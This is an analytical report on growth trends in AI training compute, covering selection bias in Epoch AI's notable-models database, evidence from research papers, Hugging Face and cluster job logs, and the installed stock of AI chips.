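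The table lacks the largest recent models. It includes 17 models released from March 2025 onwards, of which eight are Chinese. Two are OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, one is a Google DeepMind forecasting model for earth science, and none are from Anthropic. Closed models from these three companies dominated the frontier, and the companies rarely publish the information needed to estimate compute.

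This gap is large enough to affect whether growth seems to have slowed. The median for 2025 is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 1.3 times that of 2024. If ten closed models are missing, each trained with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding them would raise the median to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or four times the 2024 figure, in line with the usual trend.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by estimating training compute from test scores, as Epoch AI did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But the method depends on comparison with models whose compute is known and whose efficiency is similar. If a new model scores well because of better algorithms, the method overestimates its compute, which makes the trend too steep.

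The dashboard's 5x a year may also rest mainly on data from before 2026. Epoch AI says there that training compute among the top 5 models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At exactly 5x a year from the start of 2020, compute would have grown that much by the autumn of 2025, after 5.7 years, and by a factor of over 50,000 by November 2026. Alternatively, the series may run to late 2026, with growth closer to 4x a year, the bottom of the interval. The figures are too rounded to tell which explanation is right.

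### Did companies hold back?

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4, the largest model when Lohn retrieved his data. Training compute for the largest model therefore grew 3.9x a year over the 28 months between the two releases. This is near the lower rate that followed Lohn's kink, so the kink has held up fairly well as a description. He was also right that nobody would return to the trend of the 2010s. Growth of 11.5x a year from GPT-4 would have led to a model trained with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, 12 times as much as Grok 4.

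Lohn's expectation of restraint has held up less well, though it briefly looked right when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model was trained with an estimated ten times the compute of GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, connects its reception with growing doubts inside AI companies about scaling. Josh You of Epoch AI told the outlet he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. This was close to Lohn's argument about diminishing returns. But in the same month xAI released Grok 3, trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five months later it released Grok 4, which used even more.

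Forecasts that assumed steady growth were more accurate. Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that if training compute grew 4x a year, the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP before the end of that year. Grok 3, the first model known to pass it, came out less than two months after the year ended.

Growth of 5x a year since Grok 4 would have put the largest training run above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, about six times the largest known run. Either growth at the top has slowed, or a larger model exists whose training compute outsiders can't estimate. Few closed models from 2025 have compute estimates, so the lack of a new record is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

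### Trends by subset

The published growth rates for particular fields are old. Sevilla and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models, every 6.0 months for vision models and every 6.8 months for a mixed group that included speech, robotics and drawing. Game-playing systems had no consistent trend. Readers can track the largest models of each kind in more recent years using Epoch AI's later table, though this is much rougher than fitting a trend.

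Training compute for open-weight models grew very fast and then fell. The first open-weight model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, according to Rahman and colleagues. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, used 88 times as much compute as OPT-175B, an increase of 7.5x a year. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it was close to the largest closed models of the time. But the best-known open-weight models of 2025, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, used roughly a tenth as much, between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This looks like the catching-up pattern again, except that open-weight models did not stay at the frontier.

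The largest Chinese models kept pace with the rest of the world until 2024. Their training compute grew 3.8x a year, from 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus in August 2024. The world record grew 3.3x a year over the same period. No Chinese model in the table has exceeded GLM-4-Plus since. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, used less than half of GLM-4-Plus's compute and about a thirtieth of Grok 4's.

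The slowdown is clearest in vision. The training compute of the largest vision model grew by about 5x a year from mid-2012 to May 2018, then by only 1.9x a year up to Google's ViT-22B in February 2023. The table lists no later vision-only model with more compute. Developers increasingly trained single models on images and text together, and the table counts those as multimodal. The trend for one field can therefore flatten because its large projects have moved to another category.

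In biology, training compute has grown much faster for the largest models than for typical ones. Training the largest model took 3.9 × 10²² FLOP in 2021 and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2024, a 28-fold increase. Over about the same time, the median for notable biology models only doubled, from 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2020–21 to 7.7 × 10²¹ in 2023–24. Sevilla and colleagues found the reverse for machine learning as a whole in 2022, when compute seemed to be growing more slowly for the largest models. Each biology median comes from ten models whose compute spans five to seven orders of magnitude, so chance could easily change the median's growth by a factor of ten.

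## Why existing databases are not samples of all models

The growth rates in the previous section describe models that Epoch AI's staff had heard of, judged important and knew enough about to estimate training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that uses the same data, cautions that the notable models are not a census. The database is also not a random sample, which would be almost as good as a census for measuring growth. Large models are more likely to be in it than small ones, and how much more likely has changed over the years.

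### When a selective record still gives the right slope

A database can leave out nearly every model and still show the right growth rate. Let m be the average of log₁₀ C (the logarithm of training compute) over all models trained in a year, and r the same average over the recorded ones. The gap between them, s, is the selection bias:

r = m + s, so growth of r = growth of m + yearly change in s

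As with errors in the compute estimates, a constant s changes only the level of the trend. If recorded models always use 100 times as much compute as typical ones, s stays at 2 OOM and the slope is correct. If s grows from 1 to 2 OOM over ten years, it adds 0.1 OOM a year to the slope, so true growth of 2x a year appears as 2.5x.

The bias doesn't depend directly on how many models are missing. If p is a model's chance of being recorded, then for each year

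s = covariance of p and log₁₀ C / average of p

The covariance is positive when larger models are more likely to be recorded. If Epoch AI had recorded a random 1% of models in 2015 and a random 10% in 2025, s would be zero in both years.

Bias is less of a problem when testing for a slowdown than when estimating the growth rate. If the bias s changes by the same amount every year, it changes the slope of the trend line without bending it, so a real bend would still show up. A change in how models are recorded is worse, because it can bend a straight trend or hide a real bend.

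### Getting into the database

Epoch AI accepts a model into its database if it is reliably documented, learns from data and was actually trained. The documentation requirement mostly excludes small models. Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to be publicly known, but not necessarily the smaller ones.

Some of the largest models are missing from the databases. Rahman and colleagues point out that companies sometimes keep a large model secret, and that makers of commercial products such as the security software Darktrace often publish no technical details. If companies now hide a larger share of their largest models than they did ten years ago, s has shrunk and the recorded trend is flatter than the true one.

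A database can also include only the models its compilers find. Epoch AI's staff look through literature reviews, highly cited papers, news and the results of standard tests. When Rahman and colleagues searched for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, they checked the best performer on every test with more than 100 results on Papers With Code, a site that linked papers to their code. On Hugging Face, they looked only at models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. These methods are sensible for finding large models, but they miss most small ones.

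Small models also enter the database later than large ones. Epoch AI tries to add a release as prominent as GPT-4 within days, but may take months to add a less prominent one. The most recent months in the database therefore overrepresent large models, which makes the end of the trend too steep.

Uneven coverage of different periods probably has the opposite effect. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards and 131 from 2010 to 2018. The field's growth explains part of that difference, but Epoch AI also describes its coverage of the earlier period as less thorough. If the early entries are mostly famous models and the later ones include more ordinary work, s has fallen over time and the trend is too flat.

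Using every entry instead of only the notable ones would not avoid these problems. Epoch AI counts 1,128 of the 3,731 entries as notable, and the other 2,600 or so were not chosen by sampling. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), they include models that its staff came across during particular projects, such as studies of algorithmic progress and of AI for biology. A trend fitted to all the entries would partly reflect which subjects Epoch AI was studying and which years those studies covered.

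### Becoming notable

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised test;
- comparable historical significance;
- equal notability in some other way, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

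*Scaling scaling laws with board games* is Epoch AI's example of a paper that fails the database's inclusion criteria. Its models were small, few papers cite it, and it wasn't meant to beat existing results. Much ordinary research fits that description.

Epoch AI's criteria for "notable models" have changed. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from 2024 or earlier, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. Epoch AI had added a cost criterion by May 2025 and raised the citation threshold to 5,000 by June 2026. Its changelog doesn't mention the higher threshold, and its introduction to the database still gives 1,000. Two researchers who download the "notable models" data a year apart may be using different definitions without knowing it.

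The cost criterion could distort the slope most directly, because it depends on size. Suppose that the typical model takes 10²⁰ FLOP in year 0 and that typical compute grows 2x a year. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. Staff record only the models above a bar, which also starts at 10²⁰ FLOP. What they see after five years depends on how fast the bar rises:

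| Growth of the bar | Share of models recorded in year 5 | Recorded geometric mean, year 0 | Recorded geometric mean, year 5 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 1.4x a year |
| 2x a year | 50% | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²² | 2x a year |
| 4x a year | 16% | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²³ | 3.3x a year |

Actual growth is 2x a year in every row. When the bar rises 4x a year, it moves into the upper tail of the distribution, and compute grows much faster among the recorded models than in the whole population. The longer this continues, the closer the apparent rate gets to 4x. A fixed bar makes growth look slower than it is, because only the upper half of models clear it in year 0 but most do by year 5. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²³ FLOP has a fixed bar, so a trend fitted to that list would be too flat.

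Epoch AI's actual cost bar combines the two cases. It stays at $1 million until some model costs $100 million, then rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Epoch AI assumes in its projections that a dollar of hardware buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so even the fixed $1 million bar rises slowly in FLOP. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of a 10²³ FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars in late 2023. At that price, $100 million would buy a few times 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models at the time. The bar therefore probably switched from rising slowly to rising with the frontier within the last few years. That switch would steepen the recent trend and could hide a slowdown.

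However, cost is only one way for a model to qualify as notable. If half of the models recorded each year in the example had qualified for reasons unrelated to compute, apparent growth would be 2.6x a year instead of 3.3x. Epoch AI has cost figures for only 225 entries, so most notable models probably qualified in another way. But some of the other criteria also favour large models, especially state-of-the-art performance.

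Citations seem to favour large projects only mildly. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For papers up to 2023, they compared citations with the peak speed of the chips each paper reported. Among the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest. A list of the most-cited tenth would therefore take a little over a quarter of its papers from the best-equipped fifth. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 6,517 papers and also found that those with more computing received more citations. Neither result is strong evidence about papers with over 5,000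 citations, which are far rarer than papers in the top tenth.

The bigger problem with citations is that they take time to accumulate, which probably explains why small models nearly disappeared from the list for 2024. Collecting 5,000 citations takes even longer, while an expensive model qualifies on the day of its release. Epoch AI found that its count of notable models with compute estimates had dipped slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the count of notable models began to fall in an even earlier year. A real decline would have started in the same year in both copies, so the difference suggests a lag in the count.

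Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one came from academia. Universities certainly trained more than one model that year. Some university models will join the list as they gather citations, and this will probably lower the training-compute trend for 2025.

### How much the notability rules leave out

When Epoch AI checked its coverage of fairly large models in May 2025, it knew of at least 324 that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP in training. Only 156 of them (48%) counted as notable, and 84 (26%) were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI concluded that two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, there could easily be four times as many models as its projections of notable models suggested.

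In 2020 a model of that size would have been among the largest in the world and almost certain to count as notable. The drop to 48% confirms that the effective bar for notability has risen, but not that it has risen faster than typical compute, which would make the trend too steep. The check also doesn't measure coverage of smaller models, which is presumably much worse. These include most models trained by students, who usually can't afford a run of 10²³ FLOP.

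Two other choices affect the level of the trend more than its slope. Epoch AI prefers the largest version of each model family, and its older guide told analysts to exclude smaller versions from statistical work. This rule is right for a trend that counts each project once, at its largest size. For a trend in all released models, it makes the line too high, and also too steep if families have come to include more small versions. Suppose each family once had a single size, and ten years later the average model in a family used a tenth of the compute of the largest. The rule would then add 0.1 OOM a year to the slope.

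Sevilla and colleagues also dropped models with unusually low compute from their 2022 study. They removed any model more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within 18 months of it. They report excluding five of 123 models this way, though their chart marks seven. Removing them probably made the trend slightly steeper, because many came from new areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek, which researchers mostly took up late in the 2010s. Otherwise, since the cut-off moved with the average, it should mostly have raised the trend line rather than steepened it.

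### Missing compute estimates

Even a complete list of models would be hard to use, because 62% of the entries in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute. The database gives the number of parameters for 64% of entries, but the number of chips for only 23% and the training time for only 15%. Thompson and colleagues had the same problem when they wrote *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), because many of the papers they gathered reported too little to reconstruct the computation.

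Compute estimates are missing for different reasons among the largest and smallest models, so the gaps can bias the measured growth rate as well as make it less precise. The largest developers know their figures and withhold them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what AI companies disclose, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

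Epoch AI's method for estimating training compute from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models with known compute. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI believed had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, eight had no numerical estimate, and all eight came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

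Papers on models trained with little compute often don't report how much they used. Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers giving both the type and the number of chips rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, but a hardware-based estimate also needs the running time. They checked 240 papers that reported using GPUs and found that only 38% gave any clue to the total computation, such as running time, number of runs or tokens processed.

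One of their results is mildly reassuring. After they controlled for year, conference and topic, papers with industry authors were about as likely to report their hardware as other papers. But they couldn't check whether authors who used less compute were less likely to report it, because nobody knows how much compute the non-reporting authors used.

Growing secrecy about the largest models and better reporting of the smallest both make the measured trend too flat. In the bell-curve example, hiding the largest tenth of models lowers the average by 0.29 OOM. If that tenth gradually disappeared over five years, true growth of 4x a year would appear as 3.5x. If the smallest tenth also went from fully hidden to fully reported over the same period, it would appear as 3.1x. The citation lag and any fast-rising cost bar have the opposite effect, making the trend too steep. Nobody has measured all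 these effects together, so the direction of the total bias is unknown.

The share of models with compute estimates has also risen. Epoch AI reports that since 2010 the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, and the number with compute estimates by 18%. At those rates the share with estimates roughly doubled, reaching 44 of 70 models in 2023. Because coverage changed that much, we can't assume the bias stayed constant.

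### What a larger sample would do

Sevilla and colleagues considered how their results might change with, say, 1,000 models instead of 123. They expected most of the additions to come from less-cited papers with smaller budgets, which would lower the trend line. They expected the slope to stay the same if the additions were spread evenly across the years. For recent years, however, they expected a larger sample to shorten the doubling time, because the large-scale models, whose compute had grown more slowly than that of the rest, would make up a smaller share of it.

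The lower level is hard to dispute, but the unchanged slope also requires compute for the added models to grow at the same rate as for the original ones. Suppose compute for the original models grows 4x a year, and researchers add an equal number of small models each year whose compute grows 2x. The combined trend falls to 2.8x a year, even though the additions are spread evenly over time. Assuming equal growth would presuppose an answer to Lohn's question.

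The study estimated that from 2016 to 2022 training compute doubled every 6.7 months for all 79 models and every 5.9 months for the 60 regular-scale ones. Even if so many models were added that the large-scale ones no longer affected the trend, and compute for the added models grew at the regular-scale rate, the overall doubling time would fall only to 5.9 months. Annual growth would rise from 3.5x to 4.1x, a change well within the uncertainty of either estimate. For 2010 to 2022, both doubling times were 5.6 months, so the same additions would not shorten the overall doubling time.

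The possible shortening of the doubling time could also easily disappear. Sevilla and colleagues noted that recent low-budget papers are easier to find than old ones, but they applied this only to the decades before 2010, where they expected it to lengthen the estimated doubling time. It should matter after 2016 as well. The possible shortening adds about 0.44 orders of magnitude of growth over six years. If the low-budget models used a hundredth as much compute as the others, a rise in their share from 10% to 32% would cancel that addition.

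They also wrote that their selection favoured models that were "large and recent", and that this made their doubling times too long. It could equally have made them too short, because adding large models at the recent end of a trend line makes the line steeper. The large-scale models all date from 2015 or later, so the effect of their later arrival on the trend may have offset that of their slower growth. That would explain why leaving them out does not change the doubling time for 2010 to 2022.

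The closest thing to a real test is Epoch AI's 2024 refit, which had three times as many compute estimates. The doubling time rose slightly, from 5.6 months to 5.9. This is weak evidence against the prediction that adding small models shortens the doubling time, because the refit also covered two more years and still included only notable models. But if compute grows faster for the largest models, as it did for the top 10 in that refit, diluting the sample with small models should lengthen the doubling time instead.

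## Evidence on models that are not notable

Nobody has tracked the training compute of ordinary models directly. Most of the indirect evidence comes from research papers, the Hugging Face platform and the job logs of a few computing clusters. Chips keep improving, so training compute would grow even if nobody spent more, and any measured growth has to be compared with that baseline.

### What a flat budget buys

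In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips had grown 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a research group with a fixed budget can train models with about 7 times as much compute after five years.

To increase its training compute faster, the group has to spend more on each run. If training compute grows 4x a year, spending per run must grow about 2.7x a year. For frontier language models, whose compute grows 5x a year, spending per run must grow about 3.4x a year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that training costs are rising 3.5x a year. A group with a fixed budget can sustain this growth for a while by training fewer models. But if it used to train 20 models a year and now spends its whole budget on one, it can spend only 20 times as much on that run, which is enough for three years of growth at 2.7x a year.

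Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A study of groups with fixed budgets would therefore have found almost no growth in compute if it ended in mid-2024, but rapid growth if it began then. The estimate of performance per dollar is also an average over all spending on AI chips, most of which comes from large companies. Universities often keep chips for years, so they get the same gains later.

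### Chips in research papers

The best evidence of change over time comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025. For each paper that named its graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most researchers train on), they multiplied the number of GPUs by their theoretical peak speed, using the largest configuration if the paper listed several. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or 1.7x a year. That is an increase from less than a third of the peak speed of one A100, the chip Meta used for Llama 2, to that of four A100s.

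That is only a little faster than a flat budget would allow. If performance per dollar improved by 1.49x a year throughout, the value of the hardware used for the median paper rose by about 13% a year. At the more conservative 1.3x that Epoch AI assumes in its projections, the value rose by about 30% a year.

The true growth may be slower still. When a paper named a chip but not the number used, Chen and colleagues counted one. About half of the papers that named a chip in 2020 left out the number, compared with one in seven in 2025. If the medians include those papers, better reporting accounts for part of the rise. The medians seem to include them, because the 2020 median is below the peak speed of a single V100, the most common chip that year, even though about half of the papers that gave a number used three or more chips.

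Researchers mostly gained computing power by replacing old chips and moving to slightly larger machines. The share of papers with one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, and three to eight became more common, but only 11.7% of papers used nine or more in 2025. The most common chip that year was still the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the total computing power, so the total could have grown quickly even if the median had not moved.

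Hao and colleagues found no clear growth in the number of chips used per project. They studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others adapt to particular tasks. In each year, most projects used between one and eight GPUs. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs and a mean of 46. The mean was much higher because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs. When the number of chips stays the same, compute grows only if the chips get faster or run for longer.

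Papers often understate the hardware used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 authors, and could compare their answers with the published number of GPUs for 140 papers. Authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated for 46% of these papers, and fewer for 15%. Some respondents said they had left experiments out of the final version. This would bias the estimated growth rate only if the size of the understatement has changed over time.

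A greater difficulty is that much of this hardware was not used to train a model from scratch. Of the foundation-model papers, 48.7% were about running finished models, 36.1% were about adapting existing ones, and only 13.3% were about pretraining, the initial training on broad data. The pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest.

According to Lohn, *The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 CSET survey of AI researchers by Micah Musser and colleagues, found that the vast majority worked on something other than the general-purpose models that need extreme scale. Even among top researchers, compute needs varied by several orders of magnitude. This supports the "lower total magnitude" in his suggestion, but a survey from a single point in time can't show how fast compute use is growing.

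### Models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has far more models than any collection of papers, but much less information about how they were trained. In Lohn's snapshot from July 2023, models with fewer than a billion parameters dominated uploads and downloads. The two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters. Only about 10% of models listed a parameter count, and these were not typical of the rest, since they accounted for just over half of all downloads.

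Longpre and colleagues estimated parameter counts from file sizes, which raised coverage from 24% to 98% of the models in their sample. Their data run from June 2020 to August 2025. Weighted by downloads, the median model size grew from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, or about 12% a year. The mean grew from 827 million to 20.8 billion, or 5x a year.

A few very large models can cause a gap like that. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, received 2.8% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. If it had the same share of all downloads in 2025, it alone added about 19 billion parameters to the mean. Newly created models are more relevant to a training trend than downloaded ones. Their mean size rose even faster than that of downloaded models, while their median rose much more slowly.

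Small models still predominate in later snapshots. TechInsights' *AI Model Trends Q3 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the models published on Hugging Face had fewer than a billion parameters. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that such models accounted for 83% of all-time downloads as of August 2026.

None of these figures can substitute for training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 2-70B has 40% as many parameters as GPT-3 but took 2.7 times as much compute, because Meta trained it on almost seven times as many tokens. Parameter counts also overstate the compute used to train mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, for example, uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token.

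Downloads measure how much people use a model, not how many models they train. Old models stay popular for years. The AI Wire reports that by August no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. Software also downloads models automatically. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests fetch a small Meta model from 2022 that few people otherwise use.

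Small models also get more downloads in total because there are more of them. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, cites figures from the ATOM Project that adjust for this by comparing the ten most popular models in each size class. Among these, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

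Fine-tuned copies distort the data on uploads. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and most derivatives have the same number of parameters as their base model, so the size Alibaba chose for one model can appear thousands of times in the data. If fine-tuners switched from a base model with 1 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the median upload could become seven times larger without anyone training a new model from scratch. Counting only the base model at the root of each family tree drawn by Laufer and colleagues would remove much of this distortion, but derivatives whose uploaders list no parent would still be counted.

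*Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), by the analyst firm Omdia, reports that "small" increasingly refers to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rather than around 100 million. If the people who train small models had really increased parameters by a factor of 70 to 140, their compute would have risen by at least as much with the same amount of data, and by thousands of times if they had increased the data in proportion.

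But Omdia describes which models the market regards as small, and most users of a 7-billion-parameter model download it instead of training it. The 2025 median of 406 million parameters also suggests that the older size class is still common. Omdia's claim is worth checking against training records, because parameter counts alone are not enough to measure growth in training compute. Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, while their training compute grew several-fold each year.

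### Job logs from computing clusters

On many clusters, scheduling software logs every job, including those that never lead to a paper or a public model. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100 chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters with a total of 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published its logs. The paper also compares these logs with older ones from other companies.

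| Cluster | Period | Small jobs | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, general research | 11 months, 2023–24 | over 90% of jobs use less than one 8-GPU server, and take under 10% of GPU time (both Meta clusters) | over 66% of GPU time |
| Meta, mainly vision | 11 months, 2023–24 | as above, with more single-GPU jobs | over 52% of GPU time |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, "Kalos" | 6 months, 2023 | single-GPU jobs take under 2% of GPU time | over 96% of GPU time |
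| Alibaba | 2 months, 2020 | single-GPU jobs take over 68% of GPU time | not given |

Meta's figures give a rough idea of how small a typical job is. The 4 million jobs used about 150 million GPU-hours. If 90% of the jobs took 10% of that time, the jobs in that 90% averaged about four GPU-hours each. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per job, or roughly a quarter of the compute used to train the original Transformer in 2017. These jobs ran on fairly new chips at one of the world's richest AI companies.

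But most of those jobs did not produce a model. On Kalos, tests of existing models made up 92.9% of jobs and took 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and took 94%. A single model can also need many jobs. Meta's clusters stop any job after seven days, so a training run of several weeks appears in the logs as several jobs unless someone links them.

Counting only the jobs that finished normally could leave out most of the training compute, because a developer may well stop a run on purpose and keep the model. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, completed jobs used 20–30% of GPU resources. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster devoted to one language-model project, jobs cancelled by users took up most of the GPU time, while failed jobs took 0.3%.

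Another problem with logs from universities and public supercomputers is that many jobs have nothing to do with machine learning. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined 7,399 jobs over ten days on a GPU cluster shared by 12 departments. Chemistry reserved 38.2% of GPU time and computer science only 4.9%. Some of the chemists were probably training models too, but we can't identify those jobs from the department's name. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found the familiar imbalance on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer for scientific research, where most jobs were small and large ones took a disproportionate share of resources. We can't infer much about training from that imbalance alone either.

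None of these logs covers a full year, so none shows a trend. Comparing different clusters doesn't reliably show one either, because average job size differs more between clusters than it appears to change over six years. The average job used 1.9 GPUs at Microsoft in 2017 and 6.3 at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, a threefold difference that would be growth of 1.2x a year. But in 2020 the average was 0.7 at Alibaba and 3.7 at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, a fivefold difference. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own two clusters differed almost as much, with averages of 5.7 and 26.8.

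### How fast typical compute has grown

Only a few of the sources measure change over time, and their growth rates vary widely:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 1.49x |
| Peak speed of the median paper's chips (Chen and colleagues) | 2020–2025 | 1.7x |
| GPUs per foundation-model project (Hao and colleagues) | 2022–2024 | roughly constant |
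| Median size of downloaded models (Longpre and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 1.1x |
| Mean size of downloaded models (Longpre and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 5x |
| Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5x |

The figures from research papers are the most useful, because they describe hardware that researchers used for their own experiments. They leave out how long the chips ran, but there is a limit to how much that could have changed. For training compute to grow 4x a year on hardware that grew 1.7x, running time multiplied by utilisation would have to grow about 2.4x a year, or 75-fold from 2020 to 2025. A run that took one day in 2020 would then take 75 days in 2025, or 25 days if utilisation had also tripled. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted about four months from start to finish, so running time is unlikely to have grown this much in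 the typical paper.

If researchers lengthened their runs by 1.5x a year, as frontier developers have since 2018, typical training compute would have grown about 2.5x a year. That assumption is more generous than the evidence requires. Compute could also have grown more slowly than the hardware, if researchers who used to train small models from scratch now fine-tune existing ones or only run them. Training compute in published language research is therefore probably still growing, plausibly by about 1.5x to 2.5x a year, well below the 4x to 5x of notable and frontier models.

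This counts against the expectation of Sevilla and colleagues that a larger sample would show faster growth in recent years. Lohn suggested a lower level of compute for all models. For this group, growth also seems to be slower, so the typical model is falling further behind the largest.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond language research. Companies train many models for purposes such as detecting fraud or recommending products but rarely publish papers about them. These sources don't show whether the compute for those models is growing at 1.5x or 4x a year.

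The sources are also not enough to show whether growth has been smooth. Chen and colleagues have only six years of data, and the most common chip was the V100 in the first three years and the A100 in the last three. A research group's compute may jump when it replaces its chips and then stay flat for years. Growth across the whole field could still be smooth if groups upgrade at different times, but a few annual medians are not enough to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden change in the growth rate or a gradual slowdown.

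## Aggregate compute and what it implies for the average model

Aggregate compute is the combined computing power of all AI chips, whatever they are used for. Researchers can estimate it from the revenue that chip makers publish every quarter, whereas almost nobody counts training runs. Because aggregate compute limits the total amount of training, it may help researchers learn about models that aren't in any database.

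Epoch AI measures aggregate compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, and a GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

### New chips and the installed stock

Growth in aggregate compute can mean growth in the flow of new chips (the computing power sold each quarter) or in the stock (the total sold so far). Epoch AI estimates that the flow has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Quarterly figures can also be erratic. The computing power of the Google chips that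 Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Growth of 6x a year was unlikely to last. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier. The average chip was also 2.2 times as powerful, because buyers were switching from A100s to H100s, so the total computing power sold grew 5.8x. By then over 90% of the chips were H100s or close variants, so upgrading to newer chips could add little more growth until Blackwell arrived.

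The stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New capacity that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. From these three figures one can work backwards to 2024, and forwards on the assumption that sales keep growing 2.5x a year (in millions of H100-equivalents):

| Year | New chips | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
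|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026, assumed | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027, assumed | 83 | 137 | 2.6x |

In the last two rows, sales grow at a constant rate, but the stock's growth keeps falling towards that rate because the stock at the end of 2023 was small compared with the following year's sales. This smooth slowdown is an after-effect of the 2023 boom, though someone who plotted only the stock might blame tighter budgets. The real figures are close to the assumed ones so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6x over a year.

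A single line fitted to the stock does not show this slowdown. Epoch AI earlier reported growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, which is lower than the table's figure for 2024 and higher than its figures for later years.

### From revenue to computing power

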